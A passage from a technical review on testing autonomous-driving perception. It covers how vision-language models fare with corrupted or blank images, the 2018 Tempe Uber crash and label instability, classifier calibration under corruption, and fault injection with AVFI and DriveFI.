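| | Behaviour | 51.3 | 49.8 | 39.5 |
| People | Perception | 47.7 | 38.3 | – |
| | Behaviour | 69.5 | 54.1 | – |

GPT-4o lost at most 1.4 points when images were corrupted, and on planning it kept 97% of its grade with no image. Advice such as keeping a safe distance suits almost any scene, so a model can earn credit for it without seeing anything. Corruption lowered people's grades by about a fifth, which suggests that it hid useful information, although the human test covered only 15 of the 200 moments.

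By contrast, Qwen2-VL 72B's prediction grade fell sharply without images. Accuracy on the 200 multiple-choice perception questions differed between models in the same way.

| Model | Clean (%) | Black (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

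The first four models did about as well without images, and GPT-4o's half-point gain amounts to a single question. The last three lost between 20 and 37 points, so not every model ignored the images. Two of them fell well below the 33% expected from guessing among three options, perhaps because they often declined to choose. Declining is the right response to a black frame, but the scoring counts it as an error.

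The table does not rank the models fairly because, as Xie and colleagues state in an early version of the paper, the selection of questions favoured scenes that GPT-4o could interpret. The behaviour questions are even less useful for measuring robustness. Random choice among their four options gives 25%, and GPT-4o scored only 25.5% with clean images, so degrading the images could hardly lower its score.

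### How an unbalanced test rewards guessing

Cars mostly drive straight, and in DriveLM's original validation set "going straight" is the correct steering answer in 628 of 799 cases (78.6%). A hypothetical test of 100 frames shows the effect of this imbalance. The car goes straight in 80 frames, turns left in 10 and turns right in 10. Model A always answers "straight". Model B uses the image and gets 90% of the frames for each direction right in clear weather and 70% in fog. When the image is black, Model B picks an answer at random.

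| | Clear | Fog | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, accuracy (%) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Model B, accuracy (%) | 90 | 70 | 33 |
| Model A, average over the three answers (%) | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Model B, average over the three answers (%) | 90 | 70 | 33 |

In fog, model A beats model B by 10 points, and its accuracy curve is flat. But model A misses all 20 turns, while model B gets 14 right. The last two rows show accuracy calculated separately for each of the three possible correct answers and then averaged, which removes model A's advantage.

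Models learn to guess in this way from unbalanced training data. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a model, DriveLM-Agent, on DriveLM. It answered 95.6% of DriveLM's multiple-choice perception questions correctly with images and 90.7% without any visual features, but 64.9% when they set all the pixels to zero. The result of a blank-image test therefore depends on how the tester removes the image.

DriveBench uses a more balanced selection, but "going ahead" is still the correct answer to half of the multiple-choice perception questions. LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer every time, so it scored 50% in every condition. An extra experiment helps to show where Qwen2-VL 7B's score comes from. The original questions identify an object by its camera and coordinates, which hint at what it is probably doing. Xie and colleagues replaced the coordinates with a red box drawn in the image, so that a black image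 left no clue. Accuracy on black images then fell from 56.5% to 50.0%. The model scored 59.0% in the ordinary test. The most common answer accounts for 50 points of that, the coordinates for 6.5 and the picture for only 2.5 (five questions out of 200), so corrupting the image could hardly lower the score.

### Controls that separate robustness from guessing

A blank-image baseline lets a tester measure how much of the benefit of seeing survives a corruption:

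visual gain kept = (corrupted score − blank score) / (clean score − blank score).

Model B keeps (70 − 33)/(90 − 33), or 65%, of its visual gain in fog. For model A the formula gives 0/0, because model A had no visual gain to keep. Xie and colleagues' results on a second dataset, BDD-OIA, show why the formula is useful. Phi-3.5 had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 29.1 on clean images and 15.4 on black ones. With motion blur it scored 27.7 and kept 90% of its visual gain. In snow it scored 15.7, barely above its score on black images, and kept only 2%.

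Balancing the answers does not help if the question reveals the answer. *MMGist* (2026) attributes the problem in general image benchmarks to leading wording and to questions that general knowledge can answer. It tested five models eight times on each question, using only the text. On AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, the models answered correctly 66.7% of the time.

Some patterns in a benchmark are too subtle for a model to exploit without training on it. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) therefore proposes training a text-only model on one part of a benchmark and testing it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, this training raised the text-only score by 17.9 points. Removing suspect questions reduced a trained model's score without images from 44.7 to 32.0.

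A driving test can pair two frames that have the same question but different answers. If a car at the same coordinates goes ahead in one frame and turns left in the other, a model that always gives the same answer to the same text can get only one of them right. That model would score zero if a pair counted only when both answers were correct.

Steering a real car from text alone is harder still. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four recent general-purpose models use camera frames to drive a Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of cones in a parking lot. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. The experiment did not add noise, but the same course would make a demanding corruption test because a model can't work out where the cones are from general knowledge about traffic.

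### When the question names the corruption

A driving system must detect when its view is poor, so Xie and colleagues also tested whether the models recognise image corruption. They first mentioned the corruption in the question, for example by asking about important objects "in the snowy day". This usually lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice perception questions. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, accuracy fell by 8.0 points for GPT-4o, 10.3 for Qwen2-VL 7B and 19.6 for LLaVA-NeXT, but hardly changed for LLaVA-1.5. In some replies, the models now said that they could not answer from the image.

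Xie and colleagues conclude that many models can recognise corruption but report it only when prompted. The prompt's wording may also have made their answers more cautious. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8.7 points when the question mentioned brightness and by 9.0 when it mentioned fog, although fog usually hides much more. Asking about snow when the image is clear would help separate the two explanations. A benchmark should also count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a car can slow down when the model answers "cannot tell" but may act on a confident mistake.

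When asked directly to name the corruption, GPT-4o chose correctly 40% of the time and the best model 52%. Recognizing the corruption did not guarantee better answers to other questions. For example, the larger LLaVA-1.5 model identified 62% of the weather corruptions and 80% of the blurs, yet still answered "going ahead" to every question about movement.

The ability to identify corruption can still be useful to other software. Xie and colleagues used the model InternVL2 to identify the corruption and select a network trained to repair it, then passed the repaired images to a 3D detector, BEVFormer. Over six corruptions, the detector's mean average precision rose from 20.1 to 25.1. Nearly all of the gain came from snow, where precision rose from 6.2 to 33.0. On images with a reduced range of colours, precision fell from 25.5 to 17.4 because the repair worked badly. Like RoboDistill's image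 network, the repair networks had trained on the kinds of corruption used in the test.

Later systems recognise these corruptions much better. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that built on DriveBench. The top three teams scored 99% or 100% on its corruption questions. The winner scored 100% on them but answered only 53% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly in the final round.

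### Newer models

Results since DriveBench are mixed. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of region-specific driving knowledge with 5,053 questions, found that an older LLaVA model again scored about the same with clean, corrupted and missing images. But three stronger models lost 11 to 17 points without the image and only 1 to 4 under corruption, so each kept at least about 64% of what it gained from the image. For these models, the small losses under corruption do indicate some robustness, at least on questions that depend on the general layout of a scene.

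Models still guess, however. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that frontier models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on general and medical benchmarks when the images were removed, and sometimes described images they had not been given. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), a driving planner trained without visual input did about as well as one trained to use images and reason in words.

Vision-language-action models output a path or driving commands, sometimes along with an answer in words. Xie and colleagues did not test whether their findings apply to these outputs. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports path prediction errors that vary considerably with image conditions. In one set of tests, strong darkness raised the average path error from 0.69 to 0.94 metres and the collision rate from 0.29% to 0.54%. Heavy rain caused a smaller error than light rain, so a higher severity level is not always harder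 for the model.

The type of test can affect whether the curve looks flat. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, gave the model Impromptu-VLA a front camera image and a text description of the car's motion over the previous three seconds. On recorded drives, removing the image increased the path error by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. A car's recent motion is usually enough to predict most of what it will do next. In a closed-loop simulation of dangerous situations, removing the image lowered the safety score by 14.6%. In one run, the model braked for a stationary car when it had the image but kept going when it did not.

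Some of the closed-loop differences may be due to chance. Replacing the image with random noise, which also contains no information about the road, lowered the score by only 5.4%. Shuffling large blocks of the image features raised it by 8.0%, which He and colleagues suggest may reflect more cautious driving. The strongest evidence that the image matters is that the score fell by 31.5% when they reduced the image's resolution most severely. The same reduction raised the path error on recorded drives by only 2.6%. The model scored lower with this coarse image than with no image, so a system that detected the problem and discarded the image might have driven more safely. The model collided in 77% of the scenarios even with clean images, and the experiment covered only this model.

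An average can also barely change while individual decisions do. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, which predicts a path for the next 6.4 seconds and explains it in a sentence. Over 1,996 scenarios, dense simulated fog raised its average path error from 2.00 to 2.09 metres, and Gaussian noise with *σ* = 70 raised it to 2.30. Both errors were far below the 6.32 metres that came from continuing at the same speed and direction, but the noise changed 52.7% of the explanations.

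When an explanation changed, the path usually moved much further. It deviated from the path predicted on the clean image by an average of 21.8 metres, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. These figures combine the deviations at all 64 points of the path, so they correspond to roughly 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose monitoring the explanations to detect unreliable paths. Such a monitor would need to ignore harmless rewording, since even the mildest noise changed 18% of the explanations while adding only a centimetre to the average error. It would also need another basis for comparison, because a car driving in fog has no clean image of the same scene.

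## The 2018 Tempe crash and how a classifier should degrade

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The main source on the crash is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

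The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and kept detecting her, but it repeatedly changed its label for her, and with each change it stopped using the record of her movement. Nobody had degraded the sensor data, streetlights lit the dry road, and the system recorded no sensor faults. Noise can also cause such label changes, so the crash is a useful example of how unstable labels can mislead a planner.

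### From first detection to impact

The car was traveling at about 72 km/h in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left. The table follows NTSB investigators' reconstruction from the system's data. "Other" was the label for an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted motion | Track and reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; outside the car's path | First detection, with an estimate of her speed |
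| 5.2 | Other (from LiDAR, like all later labels) | Stationary | New object with no history and no known speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | History available |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane | No history after each switch |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No history |
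| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | History available |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | No history; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | No history; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gently |
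| 0.02 | – | – | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car hit her at about 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, contains the same timeline, although one sentence in it gives "other" as the first label.

### Why a change of label mattered

The software predicted an object's motion from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to travel along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only from her measured movement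 and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

Two of her positions would have been enough to reveal the danger. She was about 3 metres from the median 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 metres from the median, judging by the lane widths, so she was walking at roughly 1.8 metres per second. At that speed she would be 6 + 1.8 × 3.9 = 13 metres from the median when the car arrived, which is within the car's lane, about 10 to 14 metres from the median.

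The car was then still 74 metres from the point of impact. Uber's settings limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Even within these limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres.

Keeping the history alone might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before the impact, the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use the pedestrian's earlier positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the lane. It had at most a few tenths of a second of history to weigh against the goal it assigned to the class.

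After the crash, Uber changed both parts of the prediction. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road anywhere. Uber told NTSB investigators that a version from September 2018, run on the sensor data from the crash, classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version included other changes, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

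Errors in predicting motion are common in test vehicles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) sorted reports of disengagements, in which an automated system stops driving and a person takes over. Prediction accounted for about 24% of the known cases and perception for 17%. These categories describe the apparent failure rather than its root cause, so a wrong label that led to a wrong prediction could fall under either.

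### The last second before the alert

At 1.2 seconds before the impact, avoiding a collision required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. The software classed this as an emergency and held back braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but she received no warning when it began. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

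When the delay ended, the software would brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software planned to slow the car gently rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber later removed the delay and allowed hard braking even when it could not prevent a collision.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react in time to prevent the crash.

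The board also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It trained operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, but its software did not account for them.

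Uber had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the benefit somewhat. NTSB also named as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle tests.

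Any of several safeguards might therefore have prevented the death despite the unstable labels. Two of them, an attentive operator and Volvo's emergency brake, would not have depended on the classifier.

### What should change as the evidence weakens

Graceful degradation in classification has four requirements:

1. The label becomes more general, for example from "cyclist" to "road user" to "obstacle".
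2. The object's position, speed and track survive every change of label.
3. The classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy.
4. The planner acts on the most dangerous class that is still plausible.

The Tempe system partly met the first requirement because its classifier had a general label, "other". But the planner treated "other" as the least dangerous class, so the car reacted less to objects the classifier couldn't identify. A general label makes a car safer only if the planner allows for everything the label might cover.

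Suppose a cyclist is riding towards the car's lane from the left, and the classifier chooses among five classes: cyclist, pedestrian, vehicle, fixed object (such as a bin) and "nothing", for a false detection. The first three are road users, and the first four are obstacles. The table uses invented probabilities at three noise levels to show how the requirements work together.

| | Light noise | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
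|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Pedestrian | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Vehicle | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Fixed object | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Any road user | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Any obstacle | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Label reported | Cyclist | Road user | Obstacle |
| Worst plausible class | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |

The probability of a general class is the sum of the probabilities of the specific classes it contains. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) uses such sums to relate the levels of a tree of classes. They can be calculated from the output of any classifier that gives probabilities, without retraining it. The rule in the table is to report the most specific label with a probability of at least 0.8, whereas an ordinary classifier reports the most probable class. Under heavy noise, the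 most probable class is "fixed object", and a planner that relied on it would predict that the cyclist will stay still.

In the table, a class is plausible for the planner if its probability is at least 0.05. A pedestrian is the worst case because a person on foot has no protection and can change direction at once. The object's track does not depend on its classification. If the object is 4 metres from the car's lane and approaching it at 1.5 metres per second, it will reach the lane in 2.7 seconds.

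### Calibration under corruption

The method fails if the probabilities are wrong. If the classifier still gave "cyclist" a probability of 0.93 under heavy noise, the label would never become more general and "pedestrian" would not count as plausible. The first and fourth requirements therefore depend on the third.

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if 80% of its answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To measure this, a tester sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and calculates the expected calibration error:

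ECE = Σ (*n*ₛ/*N*) × |accuracyₛ − confidenceₛ|,

where *n*ₛ is the number of answers in group *s*, *N* is the total number of answers, and the accuracy and confidence are averages for the group.

Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers on clean images, 60 with a confidence of 0.95 and 40 with 0.70. If 57 of the first group and 28 of the second are correct, the accuracy matches the confidence in both groups and the ECE is 0. In fog, the confidences stay the same, but only 42 of the first group and 16 of the second are correct. The accuracies fall to 0.70 and 0.40, so the ECE rises to 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.27.

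Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran this test on image classifiers in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using 16 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption got stronger, whichever method they used to estimate confidence.

They also tested temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Engineers choose the constant to make the confidences accurate on a set of ordinary images. The correction worked well on clean and slightly corrupted images, but the calibration error rose considerably under stronger corruption, so a constant chosen in clear weather can't be relied on in fog.

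Ensembles, which average the probabilities from several networks trained separately from different random starting points, did best. When noise leads the networks to different answers, the average becomes less confident. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger did not help at medium and high strengths.

Ensembles still lost calibration under strong corruption, and running five networks takes about five times the computing, which matters in a car. The work is from 2019 and used ResNets, so its error figures don't carry over to current detectors. The idea is still used, and Vassilev and colleagues relied on a similar kind of disagreement when they compared five detectors in 2026.

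A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if it can't tell objects apart. One that ignored the image and always answered "vehicle" with a confidence of 0.6 would have an ECE of 0 on a road where 60% of the objects are vehicles. A tester therefore has to report ECE together with accuracy at each severity level.

### Errors among accepted answers

A classifier with sensible confidences can withhold a specific label when its confidence is low. Coverage is the share of objects that get a specific label, and selective error is the share of those labels that are wrong.

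With a confidence threshold of 0.8, a classifier might label 920 of 1,000 objects in light noise and get 18 wrong, a selective error of 2%. In heavy noise, a well-calibrated classifier might label only 150 and get 9 wrong (6%), while an overconfident one might label 700 and get 280 wrong (40%). A planner can rely on the labels the well-calibrated classifier does give in heavy noise, even though its coverage of only 15% makes it look much less useful.

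Ovadia and colleagues measured accuracy on only the predictions whose confidence exceeded a threshold, and repeated this for different thresholds. On blurred images, ensembles were among the most accurate methods at high confidence. But when networks trained on handwritten digits received pictures from another dataset, most methods gave confident answers even though no correct answer existed. A classifier that abstains based on confidence alone can therefore fail on an object that was missing from its training data.

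A classifier that sorts photographs can skip a picture, but a car must keep an object on its map even when the classifier leaves it unnamed, because the object is still in the road. Testers should therefore also count how many unnamed objects the planner continues to treat as obstacles. In Tempe, the planner kept "other" objects on its map but treated them as things that would not move.

### The cost of confusing distant classes

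Ordinary error rates count every wrong label equally. Bertinetto and colleagues motivate their work with a driving example, in which mistaking a lamppost for a tree matters little but mistaking a person for a tree can be fatal. Most of their experiments, however, use photographs of everyday objects, plants and animals.

They measure the severity of a mistake by how far up the class tree one must go to find a category that contains both the true class and the wrong one. In the cyclist example, confusing a cyclist with a pedestrian has a severity of 1, because both are road users. Confusing a cyclist with a bin has a severity of 2, and missing the cyclist altogether has a severity of 3. By this measure, image classifiers had made far fewer mistakes over the years, but the remaining mistakes were about as severe as before.

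One of their two remedies is to train with soft labels. Ordinary training tells the network that a picture of a cyclist is 100% cyclist. Soft labels also give some weight to related classes:

weight of class A ∝ exp(−*βd*),

where *d* is the severity of confusing A with the true class, divided by the height of the tree, and *β* controls how quickly the weight falls. In the cyclist example with *β* = 5, the weights are about 70% for cyclist, 13% each for pedestrian and vehicle, 2.5% for fixed object and 0.5% for nothing. The network then has a reason to make its mistakes among similar classes.

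The table gives the results on 608 classes from ImageNet, arranged in a tree with a height of 13.

| Training | Wrong labels (%) | Average severity of a mistake | Average severity over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.6 | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Soft labels, *β* = 30 | 31.7 | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| Soft labels, *β* = 5 | 37.3 | 6.62 | 2.47 |

With *β* = 5, each mistake was about 5% milder on average, but the network made 18% more of them. Total severity therefore rose, as the last column shows with correct answers scored as 0. This is a bad trade-off for a car unless the extra mistakes are harmless. The trade-off depends on the data: on a set of 1,010 species of living things, *β* = 30 reduced the average severity from 2.43 to 2.35 without increasing the number of errors. All these tests used clean images. To find out whether mistakes become more severe in fog, a tester has to repeat the measurement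 at each fog level.

A tree of classes also cannot fully represent danger. It gives the same severity to mistaking a pedestrian for a bin as to the reverse, although the first may kill someone and the second usually only makes the car brake. Engineers can replace the tree with a table that sets a separate penalty for each kind of mistake. But training on categories that ignore appearance may be difficult. When Bertinetto and colleagues randomly shuffled the classes in the tree, the severity scores became much worse.

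### Label changes per track

A tester measures the second requirement by following each object through a recording and counting how often its label changes, first on clean data and then at each noise level. Herzberg's label changed at five separately recorded moments and several more times between them, all within 4.4 seconds.

Label changes within one branch of the tree should be counted separately from changes between branches. Changing "cyclist" to "road user" only makes the label less specific, whereas changing "vehicle" to "bicycle" contradicts the earlier label. Accuracy should be reported alongside the count, because a classifier that called everything an obstacle would never change a label.

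A more direct test is to compare an object's predicted position one second ahead with its actual position at that time, and to check whether the error is larger just after the object's label changes. In Tempe, each prediction that Herzberg was stationary would have been wrong by about 1.8 metres after one second. If the software keeps an object's track when its label changes, as it should, the errors just after a change will be no larger than at other times.

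Label changes may also warn of unreliable predictions, like the changes of explanation that Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose to monitor.

Averaging the class probabilities over several frames makes the label change less often but delays correct changes. With an average over ten frames at ten frames per second, a new class typically takes about half a second to overtake the old one, during which a car at 72 km/h travels 10 metres. Keeping the object's track is therefore more important than keeping its label steady, because a planner can use the object's speed to react before the classifier settles.

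### Needless braking

A planner that acts on the worst plausible class will often be wrong. Even with a perfectly calibrated classifier, 19 out of 20 objects with a pedestrian probability of 0.05 are not pedestrians, and at a probability of 0.01, 99 out of 100 are not. Needless reactions annoy passengers, and hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Such collisions are a real risk for test cars. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB report does not attribute these crashes to needless braking.

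The right probability threshold for a reaction depends on how much harm the reaction does. If a reaction does harm *c* and prevents harm *C* when the object really is a pedestrian, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above *c*/*C*. Suppose hitting a pedestrian counts as 1,000 units of harm, needless hard braking as 50 and needless gentle slowing as 1. Hard braking is then justified above a probability of 0.05, and gentle slowing above 0.001. These values are invented, and assigning real ones is a matter of judgement, but a planner with a single threshold for both reactions would either brake hard too often or slow down too late.

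After the crash, Uber removed its braking delay and told NTSB investigators that hard braking due to false alarms had not increased. However, it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h, where a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 9 metres. From 72 km/h the car needs 29 metres, so it has to identify hazards from much further away, where mistakes are more likely.

A car that responds cautiously sooner can also brake more gently. At 3.9 seconds before the Tempe impact, steady braking at about 2.7 m/s² would have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds, when the software first detected an emergency, stopping in time required more than 8 m/s².

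## AVFI, DriveFI and FADE: injecting faults into a whole driving system

In Tempe, the unstable labels became dangerous because of how the rest of the software used them, which a test of the classifier alone would not have revealed. Engineers can look for such problems with closed-loop fault injection, but most injected faults have no effect. Driving software recalculates its plan many times a second, so a single wrong value usually disappears before it can affect the car's path. Much of the work on whole-system testing is therefore about finding the few faults that matter and determining whether a fault caused the crash that followed it.

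### Four injection points in AVFI

AVFI, the Autonomous Vehicle Fault Injector, is a tool from 2018 that works with the simulator CARLA. Its designers tried it on a single neural network that had learned to drive by imitation. The network receives images from one forward-facing camera, along with measurements such as the car's speed, and returns driving commands. As Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) explain in *AVFI*, the tool can interfere at four points:

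- It can alter sensor data (camera images, LiDAR points, satellite positions) or other measurements, such as speed, before the network receives them.
- It can flip bits in hardware or software, or hold them at a fixed value, for example in a command on its way from the network to the car.
- It can delay messages between components, drop them or deliver them in the wrong order.
- It can add noise to the network's weights, the numbers that training has set.

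AVFI then measures the share of trips that the car completes in time, the traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time from the fault to the first violation. If the simulation runs at 15 frames per second and the car leaves its lane 45 frames after the fault, a monitor has three seconds to detect the fault and respond.

Jha and colleagues plotted the mission success rate for each camera fault but gave no percentages in the text. They report that success fell overall and varied more between test scenarios, while violations per kilometre rose. Delaying the network's commands also increased violations significantly. The paper describes a delay of 30 frames as "a mere 2 s", but a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time, so the network's poor driving is not surprising. The network was also easy to disrupt because it had only one camera and no other sensor could correct a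 bad image.

### DriveFI's safety margin

The same group, joined by researchers from NVIDIA, then tested two industrial systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and version 3.0 of Baidu's Apollo. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) present DriveFI, which can flip bits in the graphics processor or overwrite the values that one software module passes to the next. To choose the faults, it uses a safety margin:

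*δ* = distance available − distance needed to stop.

The distance available is the distance to the nearest object in the car's path. Lane edges also count as objects, so there is a sideways margin as well as a forward one. The distance needed to stop assumes that the car brakes at the highest comfortable deceleration, *a*. On a straight road it is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed, but DriveFI calculates it numerically because the car may be turning. The car counts as safe while both margins are above zero, and a fault is critical if it reduces a positive margin to zero or less.

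In one of the paper's examples, a car is travelling on a motorway at 33.5 metres per second (121 km/h) when another car moves into its lane, reducing the margin from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then changes the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashes.

The calculation in the table uses two invented values, a comfortable deceleration of 5 m/s² and a speed of 33.9 m/s one time step after the fault. It assumes that the available distance does not change during that step.

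| Metres | Before the other car moves in | After it moves in |
|---|---|---|
| Distance available | 132.2 | 114.2 |
| Distance needed without the fault | 112.2 | 112.2 |
| Margin without the fault | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| Distance needed with the fault | 114.9 | 114.9 |
| Margin with the fault | 17.3 | −0.7 |

The same fault is harmless at one moment and critical shortly afterwards. An experimenter who picked the moment at random would usually miss it.

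### Predicting the effect of a fault without simulating it

Simulating every fault at every moment would take too long, so DriveFI first estimates the effects with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects and each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. The arrows follow the design of the driving software, running from its model of the surroundings to the raw commands, then to the smoothed commands and the car's motion, and on to the next time step. Each variable follows a bell curve whose mean is a weighted sum of its direct causes. DriveFI learns the weights from simulated drives, some normal and some with random faults.

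For the throttle fault, the calculation has five steps:

1. Simulate the drive without a fault and record every variable.
2. At one moment, set the throttle to 0.6 and remove the arrows that lead into it. Keep the recorded values of all variables that the throttle does not influence.
3. Calculate the most likely speed, heading and steering angle at the next time step.
4. Calculate the new stopping distance and the new margin.
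5. If the margin is zero or less, add the fault to a list for full simulation.

The second step makes the question counterfactual: what would have happened at this moment if only the throttle had been different? Looking up recorded moments with a throttle of 0.6 would give a misleading answer. Drivers and driving software accelerate hard mainly when the road ahead is clear, so those moments would tend to have large margins. Removing the arrows into the throttle stops the network from inferring a clear road from a high throttle.

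The fifth step is necessary because a car with a negative margin may still avoid a crash by braking harder than is comfortable.

### 98,400 candidates and 561 critical faults

Jha and colleagues defined 41 types of fault. Some push a command to its limit, such as full braking or none. Others double or halve a measured speed or position, or change an object's class, which can include making the object disappear. Applying each type at each of the 2,400 camera frames in an Apollo scenario gives 98,400 candidate faults. At nine minutes per simulation, testing them all would take 615 days, although the paper also gives a figure of 272 days without explanation.

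DriveFI's calculation took less than four hours and identified 561 critical faults in three Apollo scenarios. In full simulation, 460 of them (82%) led to a hazard, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle in its path or left its lane. Nearly all the hazards were collisions with a pedestrian.

The critical faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames. They typically occurred when a pedestrian first appeared in the software's model of the surroundings or when the car began to brake. Of these faults, 24% were in the throttle, 18% in the input to the controller that smooths the commands, and 15% in the class of an obstacle after sensor fusion. None of the faults DriveFI selected changed the class reported by the camera alone, presumably because LiDAR data would have corrected it.

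### Guided against random search

By comparison, about 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards. Jha and colleagues report that DriveFI is 3,690 times faster than testing every candidate fault, which is 615 days divided by four hours. But the four hours exclude the 54 hours needed to simulate the selected faults, and the 615 days cover only one of the three scenarios. Testing every candidate in all three would take 1,845 days, so DriveFI is about 760 times faster once the simulations are included. Training the Bayesian network also required 20 to 50 random injections for each type of fault. If each took nine minutes, the factor falls to between 120 and 250, which is still a large speedup.

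The failure of random injection is harder to interpret. If 460 of the 295,200 candidates in the three scenarios are hazardous, 5,000 random draws from the same list should include about eight hazardous ones, and the chance of drawing none is about 1 in 2,400. The random experiments must therefore have differed from the guided ones in more than the method of selection. About half of the random ones appear to have been bit flips in the graphics processor, which the team ran only on DriveAV. Others set variables to random values instead of extreme ones. A fair comparison would give both methods the same faults, scenarios and number of runs.

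It is also unclear how many hazards DriveFI missed, because nobody simulated most of the 294,639 candidates it rejected. If one in a thousand of them were hazardous, DriveFI would have missed about 295, or 39% of all the hazards. The Bayesian network predicts only one step ahead and assumes its variables are related linearly, so it could miss a danger that builds up slowly. No vehicle followed the test car in any of the scenarios, so a fault that made it brake needlessly could not cause a rear-end collision.

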